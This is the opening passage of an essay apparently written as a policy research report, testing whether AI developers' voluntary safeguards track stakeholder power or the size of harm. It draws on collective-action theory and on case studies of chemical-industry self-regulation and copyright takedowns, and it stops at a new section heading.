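# Do AI developers' voluntary safeguards follow stakeholder power rather than the size of the harm?

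## The question and five possible explanations

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems restrict what they will do, often going further than any law spells out. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rule book for the models behind ChatGPT, the model should refuse requests for the full lyrics of a song still in copyright. Yet the Associated Press (2025) reported that when RAND Corporation researchers asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude about suicide, the chatbots generally declined the most dangerous questions but replied inconsistently to less extreme ones that could still hurt someone. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself drew a similar contrast in their lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary of the case by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

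Music publishers have lawyers, trade associations and a long record of suing. People who turn to a chatbot at a low point in their lives have none of these, at least as a group. AI developers may protect whoever can hurt them and neglect everyone else, but this contrast doesn't establish that, because lyrics and suicide differ in more than the power of the people affected. A request for lyrics is recognisable from a single sentence, while a user's despair may only become clear over weeks of conversation. Copyright law is also older and more detailed than the law on what a chatbot may say to a suicidal person.

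### What counts as a voluntary safeguard

A voluntary safeguard is a limit that a company puts on its own product or conduct without a law specifically requiring it. It still counts as voluntary if the company adopted it because it feared a law or a lawsuit.

The line between voluntary safeguards and legal compliance is blurred, as song lyrics show. Copyright law makes unlicensed copying risky, but it doesn't require a chatbot developer to refuse requests for lyrics. A developer could buy a licence, or reproduce the words and risk a lawsuit. OpenAI chose refusal, and its *Model Spec* lists this under a rule about respecting creators, separate from the rule about obeying applicable law. When local law forces the model to leave out something the *Model Spec* would otherwise allow, the model has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. In the sample refusal of lyrics, the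 model gives no such notice. It declines and offers to discuss the song's themes.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first (2024) version of the rules, objected to a company presenting its own preference as a legal requirement. The complaint is fair and applies well beyond OpenAI, since outsiders often can't tell which of a company's limits its lawyers insisted on. But it would be a mistake to exclude every safeguard that lawyers influenced. Very few would remain, and the exclusion would settle the main question by definition, because the threat of a lawsuit is one of the main ways outsiders exert power over a company.

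### Why power and harm come apart

A stakeholder is a person or group that can affect a company or be affected by its conduct. Stakeholder power is the ability to put pressure on the company by suing, lobbying, striking, withholding business or generating publicity. The size of a harm is the number of people hurt multiplied by how badly they are hurt. One might expect stakeholder power to rise with the size of the harm, since a harm that affects more people gives more people a reason to complain.

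The economist Mancur Olson (1965) gave the standard reason to doubt this in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He studied collective goods, which are benefits that reach every member of a group whether or not they helped pay for them, such as a favourable tariff or a cleaner river. A rational, self-interested member compares the cost of acting with their own share of the benefit and ignores the rest of the group's gain. Suppose a policy change is worth $10 million to a group and a campaign to win it costs $1 million. If five firms split the benefit equally, each gains $2 million, and any one of them would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign. If a million people split it, each gains $10, so nobody will fund the campaign, even though the group would be $9 million better off.

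In general, a member will act alone when their share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by the total gain. Here that ratio is one tenth. Each of the five firms holds a fifth of the gain, well above that ratio, while each of the million people holds only a millionth.

Olson adds that large groups also face a higher organising cost, which is what a group must spend to find its members, get them to agree and act together before it can put pressure on anyone. Likewise, a few people who each bear a heavy loss (a concentrated interest) have reason to organise, while many people who share a thinly spread loss (a diffuse interest) mostly don't. His evidence came from American lobbying. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, while the National Consumers' League had enrolled well under 0.01% of the country's consumers. He ended the book with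 what he called the forgotten groups, among them migrant farm workers, who had urgent interests in common but no lobby.

Olson argued that a single industry is powerful on matters that concern it narrowly, because it is usually the only organised party. He denied that business as a whole always wins, since it is another large group, and pointed to its failure to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare. Large groups can also gain power as a by-product of organising for another purpose. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journals and its help against malpractice suits, and could then use the organisation for politics. A union formed to bargain over wages has already done most of the work of organising when a new threat to its members appears.

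The sociologist Pamela Oliver raised a more basic objection, that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, so size can help collective action as well as hinder it. Olson partly allows for this, since he accepts that a group with a few unusually interested members may act when one whose members are equally interested would not. One person with a large enough legal claim can also impose costs on a company by suing, without organising anybody. A group's size is therefore a poor measure of its power, and it matters more whether the group has an organisation, money, a right to sue or a few members with a lot at stake.

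While Olson explains who organises, the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified the politics that follows by how a policy distributes its costs and benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book Wilson edited on American regulatory agencies, gives the four combinations. When costs and benefits are both widely spread, the result is majoritarian politics, and when both fall on small groups, it is interest-group politics. Concentrated benefits with widely spread costs produce client politics. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives the example of river and harbour works, where one district gets the harbour and every taxpayer pays a little. Concentrated costs with widely spread benefits, as in closing a tax loophole, produce entrepreneurial politics. The name fits because somebody, perhaps a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, has to take up the cause for people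 who won't take it up themselves.

Clean air shows what Wilson adds to Olson's account, which does not explain why diffuse interests sometimes win. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes people who want to breathe clean air as a classic large and disorganised population, each with a little to gain, facing a relatively small number of companies that bear most of the cost. On Olson's reasoning alone, they should lose. Yet DeLong, writing in 1982, described fifteen years of explosive growth in American regulation of the environment, health and safety, and consumer products.

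Wilson was writing about governments. A company that writes its own rules usually bears much of the cost itself, in engineering time or annoyed customers, so its safeguards differ mainly in who benefits. A refusal to print lyrics benefits a small set of rights holders, so bargaining over it resembles interest-group politics. A safeguard against dangerous advice benefits scattered users, most of whom will never know that it helped them. One would expect companies to do little about such a safeguard until someone makes it a public cause. Wilson's scheme is harder to apply when nobody can predict who will bear the costs and who will benefit, as is common with new technologies. DeLong credits this objection to the legal scholar Peter Schuck.

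A third theory concerns how managers decide which stakeholders deserve attention. In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers notice stakeholders according to their power, legitimacy and urgency. Stakeholders have power if they can impose their will on the company, whether by force, money or reputation. Their claim is legitimate if it is generally seen as proper, and urgent if it is critical to them and can't wait. Managers give the most attention to groups that seem to them to have all three attributes, and little to groups with only one. Their example of a group with two is the residents of the Alaskan coast after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The residents' claims were legitimate and urgent, but they had little power of their own and depended on the state government and the courts to press the company for them. Weak victims can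 therefore get managers' attention if a powerful ally supports them. Researchers studying a safeguard have to look for such allies before describing its beneficiaries as powerless.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Stakeholder power is only one possible explanation for developers' voluntary safeguards. Wilson thought a one-factor theory of regulatory politics "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". This section distinguishes five explanations.

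Developers may respond to harm, putting their effort where people suffer most. They may give way to pressure from powerful groups, which is the suspicion behind the lyrics example. They may follow the law, extending existing legal duties to a new product with some margin for safety. They may choose protections that are cheap to build and don't spoil the product. Or they may act on their own beliefs and guard against what they themselves fear. Wilson saw something similar in government agencies, whose choices he thought owed a good deal to what their executives had learned in college a decade or two earlier. A laboratory whose staff worry about engineered pandemics might well restrict biology questions before any official or plaintiff asks it to.

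| Explanation | Which safeguards come first | How fast they come | How strong they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Those against the gravest damage, whoever suffers it | As soon as good evidence of the danger appears | In proportion to the damage |
| Pressure | Those that protect groups able to sue, lobby, strike or embarrass the company | Soon after such a group acts or credibly threatens to | Enough to end the dispute, and weak for everyone else |
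| Law | Those close to an existing legal duty | Around new statutes and court rulings, with differences between countries | Up to the legal line plus a margin |
| Cost | Those that are easy to build and lose few customers | When the technique becomes cheap, regardless of complaints | Up to the point where the product or revenue suffers |
| Belief | Those against dangers that staff and founders already feared | Early, before visible damage or outside demands | High for the feared danger even at some expense, thin elsewhere |

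One qualification to the pressure row is that a company may act before it is threatened. Economists have modelled this as pre-emption, in which firms regulate themselves just strictly enough that their opponents no longer find it worth fighting for a law or a judgment. The safeguard then arrives before any visible campaign, so outside observers can mistake it for an act of conscience.

Pressure and law are also hard to tell apart, since the power to sue comes from law, but some cases distinguish them. If two groups hold the same legal right and the company protects only the one with lawyers on retainer, legal duty can't fully explain the protection. If equally vocal groups live on both sides of a border and the company protects only those in the country whose law requires similar protection, law is the better explanation.

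Most safeguards fit several rows of the table at once. Pressure, law and cost all predict OpenAI's refusal to print lyrics. Harm predicts it only weakly because, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec* observed, most lyrics are free to read anyway. OpenAI's ban on detailed instructions for biological weapons has the same top rank as its rule on creators, though the possible victims of such a weapon include nearly everyone and have no association to represent them. OpenAI forbids only one kind of content in all circumstances, sexual content involving minors, and this rule doesn't single out one explanation either. The harm is grave and the criminal law is severe. Children can't sue or lobby by themselves, which counts against a crude version of the pressure explanation, but adults organise very effectively on their behalf.

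The companies' stated reasons are of limited help in answering this question. *OpenAI Just Wrote the Constitution for Every AI That Will Ever Exist*, a personal blog post, lists three goals behind OpenAI's rules: being useful to developers and users, preventing serious harm, and preserving the company's "license to operate". If that summary is accurate, OpenAI openly names both preventing harm and protecting itself as motives, and almost any rule it might write would serve one or the other.

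### Two traps, and what a fair test looks like

The pressure explanation can easily become circular. If a company changes its product after one group complains but does nothing for another, an observer may conclude that the first group was powerful and the second weak. No case could then count against the theory, because the company's response is both the evidence of power and the thing that power is supposed to explain. Olson criticized a similar habit among writers on business, who asserted that political power naturally goes to those who hold property but never explained how. The theory of Mitchell, Agle and Wood carries the same risk, because its attributes are the ones that managers perceive, and the easiest evidence to get of what managers perceive is what they do.

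Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring a group's power before looking at the company's response, using indicators such as the group's budget, membership, legal rights, court record and share of the company's revenue. Counting protests or lawsuits instead could give a score of zero to a group so strong that the company gives way before the group needs to protest or sue.

Harm can also create power, which makes the two harder to separate. A death can draw press coverage that gives the bereaved family leverage. If the company acts only after that coverage, it might be responding to the death or to the headlines. The timing can help show which, because acting before anyone outside knew of the damage suggests a response to the harm, while waiting a year and then acting in the week of a lawsuit suggests a response to pressure.

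The word "harm" is also ambiguous. It can mean damage already done or expected damage, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, and the two measures can rank the same risks in opposite orders. Suppose one use of a product contributes to 100 deaths a year, while another has never killed anyone but has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. The first use has done more damage, but the second has ten times the expected damage, at 1,000 deaths a year. If the second use's probability were one in a million, its expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, and the first use would be worse on both measures. Nobody knows such probabilities to within a factor of 100, so reasonable people can disagree about which safeguard "follows the harm".

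Regulators face a version of this problem. In DeLong's account of Wilson's book, officials at the US Food and Drug Administration dread approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, far more than the deaths of patients whom a drug awaiting approval might have saved. The children injured by a bad drug can be identified, but usually nobody can tell which patients died because of a delay. A developer may likewise focus on damage that people can see and trace to its product. It may instead focus on a catastrophe that has never happened but that its staff find vivid. In that case, the harm and belief explanations predict the same safeguard, and only an outside estimate of the risk could distinguish them.

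A good test therefore holds as much as possible constant, ideally by comparing how one company handles the same content or harm when a single factor changes. Using one company keeps the beliefs of its staff roughly constant, and using one kind of content does the same for the cost of detecting it. If the only difference is then who complains, or which legal ground they cite, a difference in treatment has few other possible explanations. Researchers can occasionally run this as an experiment. More often they have to rely on a natural comparison, such as two groups of victims of the same feature, or one group before and after it gained a legal right, where other things will also differ.

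The pressure explanation would be hard to defend if companies regularly built expensive safeguards early for people without organisation, strong allies or legal support. It would also be hard to defend if well-organised groups with a serious grievance repeatedly got nothing.

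## Chemical plants that cut toxic emissions voluntarily

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress responded with a law that requires factories to disclose publicly which toxic chemicals they release and how much of each. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes their reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The first figures, for 1987, came out in June 1989. Researchers can use the data to compare thousands of plants and study which ones cut their emissions and why.

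The Duke University economist James Hamilton (2009) explains in his *Introduction* to a book about the inventory that the reporting law mainly covers manufacturers with ten or more employees that handle more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. For each such chemical, the plant must report how much it released into the air, water and ground, and how much it sent elsewhere. The law doesn't require the plant to release less. Many of the listed chemicals were otherwise unregulated in the early years, so a plant that cut its releases of them was usually adopting a voluntary safeguard.

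Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, report that toxic emissions had fallen by between 38% and 51% since 1987, depending on the class of chemical. They also cite evidence that firms in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures first appeared, and that those whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

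In the EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the political scientists Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan point out that companies estimate many of their releases instead of measuring them, and that their methods differ. A plant can therefore report a cut when only its estimation method has changed. Nobody collected comparable figures before 1987, so it's impossible to tell how fast emissions were already falling.

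### Cancer cases and voter turnout

Hamilton (1999), in *Exercising Property Rights to Pollute*, used the early figures to test both harm and pressure as explanations for how far plants cut their releases of airborne carcinogens between 1988 and 1991. He measured harm by the number of cancer cases expected from a plant's emissions, and pressure by voter turnout in the surrounding area, as a sign of how likely residents were to act together. He also accounted for how much each plant released in 1988, since a plant that releases more has more to cut.

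Chemical plants cut their emissions more when those emissions were estimated to cause more cancer cases. Plants in areas where more people voted also made larger cuts.

Expected cancer cases depend on how much of a chemical is released, how potent it is, and how many people breathe it. If two plants each release ten tons of the same carcinogen, one beside a city and the other in a desert, the plant beside the city will cause far more cases. Hamilton's results suggest it would also tend to cut its emissions more. They also suggest that if two plants endanger their neighbours equally, the one whose neighbours vote more would tend to cut more.

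Voter turnout is an indirect measure of power over a factory, since plant managers aren't elected. In a study of political power and the environment across American states, Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999) defend the measure because less powerful people are less likely to vote and also less able to influence politics in other ways, such as by giving money. Researchers can also measure turnout without looking at what the company did, which avoids circular reasoning.

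How turnout affects a plant's emissions is less clear. *Environmental Justice* (2014), an EPA working paper, found that plants in counties with higher turnout face more regulatory activity. Some managers may therefore have been reacting to officials, who were reacting to voters. That would still be a kind of pressure, but it would depend on the state's legal powers, and residents with the same turnout but no regulator to act on their behalf might achieve much less.

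The result for harm is open to a similar doubt, because a plant likely to cause more cancer cases is also likely to face more lawsuits and angrier neighbours. Still, Hamilton's finding rules out the view that the size of the harm makes no difference.

In *Do Community Characteristics Influence Environmental Outcomes*, Arora and Timothy Cason tested three explanations of where emissions end up. Companies might pollute more in neighbourhoods with many nonwhite residents, with low rents and incomes, or with residents who are least likely to organise. Arora and Cason used the 1990 census to explain each zip code's releases in 1993, controlling for its releases in 1990. They found some support for all three explanations, though it varied by place. A larger share of nonwhite residents was associated with higher releases in the southeastern states, mostly outside the cities. Income and unemployment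 also mattered, particularly in the southeast. Traits they associated with political action, such as education and the number of households with children, mattered mainly outside urban areas.

The explanation based on rents and incomes also raises the question of how to measure harm. If harm means lost property value and wages, a ton of pollution does less harm in a poor district than in a rich one, so a company reduces harm by moving its emissions to the poor district. But if the poor district is more crowded, the same move increases harm as Hamilton measured it, by counting cancer cases. Counting the people hurt at least keeps a group's poverty from making its injuries look smaller.

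Publicity can partly substitute for organisation. Campa, who matched the inventory to the locations of newspapers, estimated that plants making final goods would have 11% higher emissions if they had no newspapers within 20 miles. The figure doubled for plants in counties with an extreme number of cancer deaths. Newspapers seem to have the most effect where there is a serious harm to report, so harm and pressure may reinforce each other.

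### How companies give way before anyone organises

Turnout measures people's readiness to act, and a plant may cut its emissions even if no one has acted. The model in Maxwell and colleagues explains how pre-emption could lead to this.

The model has three stages. First, the companies in an industry decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They can't reverse the decision later, perhaps because they have built a cleaner process into the plant. Citizens then see these cuts and decide whether to organise. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the government orders a further cut whose size depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever limits apply.

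The companies plan their cuts by anticipating how citizens will respond. Citizens who want a stricter rule must first spend resources on organising, which here includes learning what the pollution does to them, and then on lobbying. A voluntary cut spares them both expenses, so they will settle for a smaller cut than the one they could have won. The companies look for the smallest cut that leaves citizens no better off fighting than doing nothing, and make it if it costs them less than the fight would.

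Cuts that companies have already made also change any later fight over emissions. Once the air is cleaner, citizens gain less from further cuts, and companies resist them harder because they have already used the cheap ways to reduce emissions.

How much the companies offer depends on the citizens' organising cost. If it is very high, citizens wouldn't fight even if the companies did nothing, so the companies do nothing. Economists would call these citizens blockaded. At moderate organising costs, the companies offer just enough to prevent a fight, and they have to offer more as that cost falls. At very low organising costs, preventing a fight may require so large a voluntary cut in emissions that the companies would rather make none and risk government regulation. But if lobbying is expensive enough, the companies may still find it worthwhile to prevent a fight even when citizens can organise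 for free.

Under this model, the most powerful groups do not necessarily get the best voluntary safeguards, because a group that can organise almost without effort may instead get a law, or a long fight over one.

### A simplified example

The following example is invented and leaves out most of the model. Suppose that a group fights only if its remaining loss is greater than its organising cost, and that it always wins if it fights. A company that wants to avoid the fight has to reduce the group's loss until it equals the organising cost:

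loss removed = total loss − organising cost

If the organising cost is greater than the total loss, the company removes nothing.

Harm A costs a million people $10 each, or $10 million in all, and organising would cost them $12 million. Harm B costs five film studios $400,000 each, or $2 million in all, and they can organise for $100,000. The company ignores harm A and removes 95% of harm B, although A is five times as large. If a campaign group with a good mailing list lowers the organising cost for A to $4 million, the company has to remove $6 million of the loss to keep people from organising.

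| Case | Total loss | Organising cost | Loss removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | $10 million | $12 million | $0 | 0% |
| Harm B | $2 million | $100,000 | $1.9 million | 95% |
| Harm A, once organising is cheaper | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | 60% |

The size of the harm still matters. Once organising is cheaper, the million people get over three times as much relief as the studios, even though their organising cost is forty times as high. The company arguably now puts most of its effort into the greater harm if effort is counted in dollars, though it still favours the studios in the share of harm it removes. The example also makes organising look too easy for the million people, because it treats them as one decision-maker. Olson objected that each of them would wait for the others to pay.

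Very cheap organising can leave people worse off. Suppose that harm A causes a $10 million loss and a campaign against it succeeds only half the time. The company spends $1 to remove each dollar of loss, and a fight costs it $1 million in lobbying. A fight would therefore cost the company $6 million on average, with $1 million going to lobbying and an average of $5 million to removing the loss. The people fight only if half of their remaining loss is greater than their organising cost. If organising costs $2.5 million, the company can prevent a fight by removing $5 million of the loss, and it does so. If organising costs only $1 million, the company would have to remove $8 million to prevent a fight, so it prefers to fight. The people then win $5 million on average but spend $1 million on organising, which leaves them $1 million worse off than when organising cost $2.5 million.

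Maxwell and colleagues draw the same lesson from the full model and warn that public funding for consumer advocates could leave consumers worse off. They also prove that citizens who accept a voluntary cut end up better off than if they had fought companies that had cut nothing, provided that one side's lobbying doesn't much change how effective the other's is.

This endorses self-regulation less strongly than it may seem to, because it compares voluntary cuts with an expensive fight in which citizens are already at a disadvantage. A large group has more trouble with free riders than a handful of companies does. Maxwell and colleagues show that such a fight produces less pollution control than would be best for citizens and companies together. A voluntary cut may be even smaller and still suit citizens better, because it saves them the cost of fighting.

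### Testing the model across American states

The main prediction is that companies make larger voluntary cuts where the threat of regulation is greater. To test it, Maxwell and colleagues tracked releases of 17 toxic chemicals across the American states from 1987 to 1992. These releases, which were still unregulated when they wrote, fell by 40%. For each state and year, they divided the releases by the value of the goods that the main polluting industries shipped. They measured the threat of regulation by membership per head of population in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, because people who belong to such groups are already partly organised.

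Pollution could lead people to join conservation groups, or cause people who care about clean air to move away. The study therefore replaced each state's actual membership with a figure predicted from traits such as its level of education, its population and its vote in the 1988 presidential election. States with higher predicted membership released less per dollar of goods shipped and achieved larger reductions between 1987 and 1992. States with bigger polluting industries released more per dollar, presumably because those industries had more political weight. Emissions were lower in more densely populated states, as one would expect if companies or governments also respond to the number of people at risk.

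The test has two weaknesses. Education and voting habits could affect emissions in other ways, for instance if states with more graduates attract cleaner factories. Conservation membership reflects how much people care about the environment as well as how well organised they are, as the authors acknowledge. Concern and organisation both make regulation more likely, but only organisation corresponds to the organising cost in the model.

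In a paper in the EPA proceedings, Kraft, Abel and Stephan found a similar pattern by a different method. Using data on 11,353 plants, they calculated each state's ratio of plants that reduced their toxic releases between 1991 and 1997 to plants that increased them. Of the factors they tried, conservation membership had the most influence on this ratio. They had much less success explaining which states' plants reduced the waste they generated, as distinct from the amount they released. One possible reason is that neighbours and journalists watch releases more closely than waste that a plant treats or recycles.

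Later research has weakened another piece of evidence in Maxwell and colleagues. In 1991 the EPA's 33/50 Program invited companies to cut their releases of the same 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, with no penalties for failing to do so. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues thought the programme might have signalled that federal rules were coming. But Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that joining the programme was not associated with the decline in a plant's releases, which seemed to have other causes. Whether a company had joined was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. A threat of regulation could still have been one of the causes, because it would have applied to plants whether or not they had joined.

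### Responsible Care

Companies that cut emissions to pre-empt regulation also have a free-rider problem, because each would rather its competitors paid for the cuts. In the model, an industry that can coordinate its cuts pre-empts regulation over a wider range of organising costs than one whose members act separately. This gives an industry a reason to make its promises through a trade association.

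The American chemical industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) traces the programme to the industry's poor reputation after Bhopal and other accidents. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's failings also hurt companies that had been careful.

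Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating any amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

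The sociologist Lauren Edelman had described the risk in such arrangements in her work on how employers responded to American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed the courts and the public that they took the law seriously, whether or not these changed who got hired and promoted. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts visible structures that stand in for the result. It need not involve deceit, since managers may sincerely believe that the new office is the solution, and courts may come to agree.

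King and Lenox could measure results rather than structures because the inventory recorded plants' emissions. They assembled data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

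Large and well-known firms, and firms that specialised in chemicals, were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than other firms of their size and type, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about two. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an observer who looked only at members' progress might have called the programme a success.

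King and Lenox were careful about blaming the programme. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so this method had few changes in membership to measure. They also suggested that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme may also have drawn critics' attention to non-members, who then cleaned up faster. Either way, they found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster.

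*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to account for firms choosing whether to join. Firms that expect trouble reducing their pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The paper therefore uses influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect the plant being studied. Dow Chemical, for instance, might join because of political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, which wouldn't in itself make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow transfers cleaner technology from one plant to the other, and the paper includes statistical checks for this.

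An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found no reduction in pollution per employee from membership, and a few versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7–9%. The published version, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline. Companies may have relaxed their efforts because membership protected them from criticism, as King and Lenox had proposed to explain their own results.

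### Outside checks

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says the industry association resisted the research at first but then replaced the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining and helping members that fell short. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study period ended before outside certification began in 2002, so their results apply only to the old programme.

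The evidence on the reformed programme is more encouraging but more limited. King reports that members became more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. He also found that Responsible Care had raised the share prices of chemical firms by easing public concern. Higher share prices are weak evidence that the programme cut emissions, because investors would also reward a programme that reassured the public without cutting them. A stronger test would repeat the comparison of members with similar non-members for the years after 2002.

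King and Lenox had already pointed to an industry where self-regulation seemed to work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can find out how a company is doing and have no stake in hiding it.

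In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised the EPA to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

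Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, perhaps because plants volunteered for different reasons. Managers who volunteer without a threat probably already want to comply, and regular inspections help them keep their promise when it becomes expensive. Managers who sign because officials have threatened them may only want to end the threat. If so, a threat can get them to make a promise without getting them to keep it. Voluntary cuts made to pre-empt regulation have the same weakness whenever a company can reverse them. The model in Maxwell and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that companies can't reverse their cuts.

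### From emissions to AI

Most of the theory of pre-emption is not specific to chemicals. An AI developer can also consider who might organise against it and how little would satisfy them. Like chemical companies, AI developers share a reputation, since an accident with one company's chatbot may make the public distrust the others. King and Lenox observed that when companies share a reputation, their trade association can protect them by changing public opinion of the industry without changing its practices. A developer's promise to assess its models for danger also resembles the Responsible Care codes if it commits the company to a procedure without specifying which results are acceptable. Several of the AI companies' joint pledges take this form.

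The victims are less comparable. People who live near a chemical plant share a local newspaper, vote in the same elections and can meet in person. People harmed by a chatbot may live in many countries and never learn of one another, so voter turnout would not measure their power. They would probably find it harder to organise than a plant's neighbours, though a platform with a public forum, or a lawyer who advertises for clients, could quickly make it easier.

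The largest difference between chemical plants and AI products is that emissions can be measured. A pound of benzene is the same substance whichever company releases it, and toxicologists can estimate how many cancers it will cause in a given population. There is no comparable unit for bad advice or a humiliating fake photograph. No public database lists how many people each AI product has hurt and how badly, and much of the evidence is in conversations that only the company and the user can see. Without the emissions inventory, King and Lenox would have had only the program's six codes and each member's signed self-assessment, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Research on AI safeguards often has to rely on a company's rules or on tests of a few hundred requests instead of measured outcomes.

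Even for chemicals, good measurement depends on the law. Inside Climate News reported on recent EPA rules for emissions from plants that expose more than 5 million people to an increased risk of cancer. The agency had forced 20 plants to monitor their emissions temporarily, and ProPublica found that half of them would have violated the new standards. Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, his administration said it would reconsider the rules, and it let companies apply for two-year exemptions in the meantime.

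## Copyright takedown, and nude images reported on X by two routes

Complaints are easier to study on online platforms than at chemical plants or AI developers. Platforms such as YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) receive millions of complaints and publish some figures about them. Anyone can complain, so researchers can test how platforms respond by filing complaints of their own. In the United States, a federal statute has supported people who report copyright infringement since 1998, but until May 2026, people who reported nude images of themselves posted without their consent had little to rely on except the platform's own rules.

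### Notice, removal and damages

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives companies that host other people's files a safe harbour, which is a legal rule that shields them from liability if they meet certain conditions. If a user uploads a pirated film, the host owes the film's owner no damages, provided that it didn't know about the copy, didn't profit directly from infringement it could have controlled, and removes the copy promptly once the owner notifies it. The host must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, but it doesn't have to search for pirated files.

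The copyright owner, or an agent, starts a takedown by sending the host a notice that identifies the work and the copy, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The host takes the file down and tells the user. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury, giving a name and address and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues first. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice can be liable for the damage it causes, but a sender who makes an honest mistake, even a careless one, generally isn't liable.

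Statutory damages give hosts a strong reason to comply. These are sums set by law that a claimant can win without proving how much it lost. For copyright they run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In 2019 a jury awarded record labels $1 billion against the internet provider Cox, almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works. TorrentFreak, a copyright news site, reported in *Record Labels Fire Back at Cox in $1B Supreme Court Piracy Case* (2025) that the labels argued Cox's internal discussions proved it had understood its legal risk and put profits first. An appeals court threw out the award, but it had shown other companies how much a jury might make them pay.

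Such sums can lead a host to remove a video even when it is fairly sure the video is lawful. Suppose a disputed video would earn the host $5 and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $30,000. Keeping the video is profitable only if the chance of being sued and losing is below one in 6,000.

Not every copyright owner can make this threat, because in general owners can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began. Film studios and record labels routinely register their works, but hardly anyone registers a photograph they took of themselves. Such a person can send a notice just as a studio can, but the studio has far more money at stake if the host ignores it.

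The host faces no such threat over most other harmful posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so a person harmed by a post can usually sue only the user who wrote it. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith, which leaves them free to remove a post or keep it. It makes exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law, and the second exception lets copyright owners sue platforms. If Section 230 applied in the example above, the cost of losing a lawsuit would drop from $30,000 to roughly zero. The host would then keep any post that earned it money unless advertisers, journalists or its own staff objected.

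A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual picture of a real person, either photographed or AI-made, created or shared without their consent. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that 48 American states had passed laws on such images, but these mainly punished whoever shared the picture, if the police could identify them. The laws did little to get the picture off the internet, which is what victims most urgently need.

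### YouTube goes further than the law

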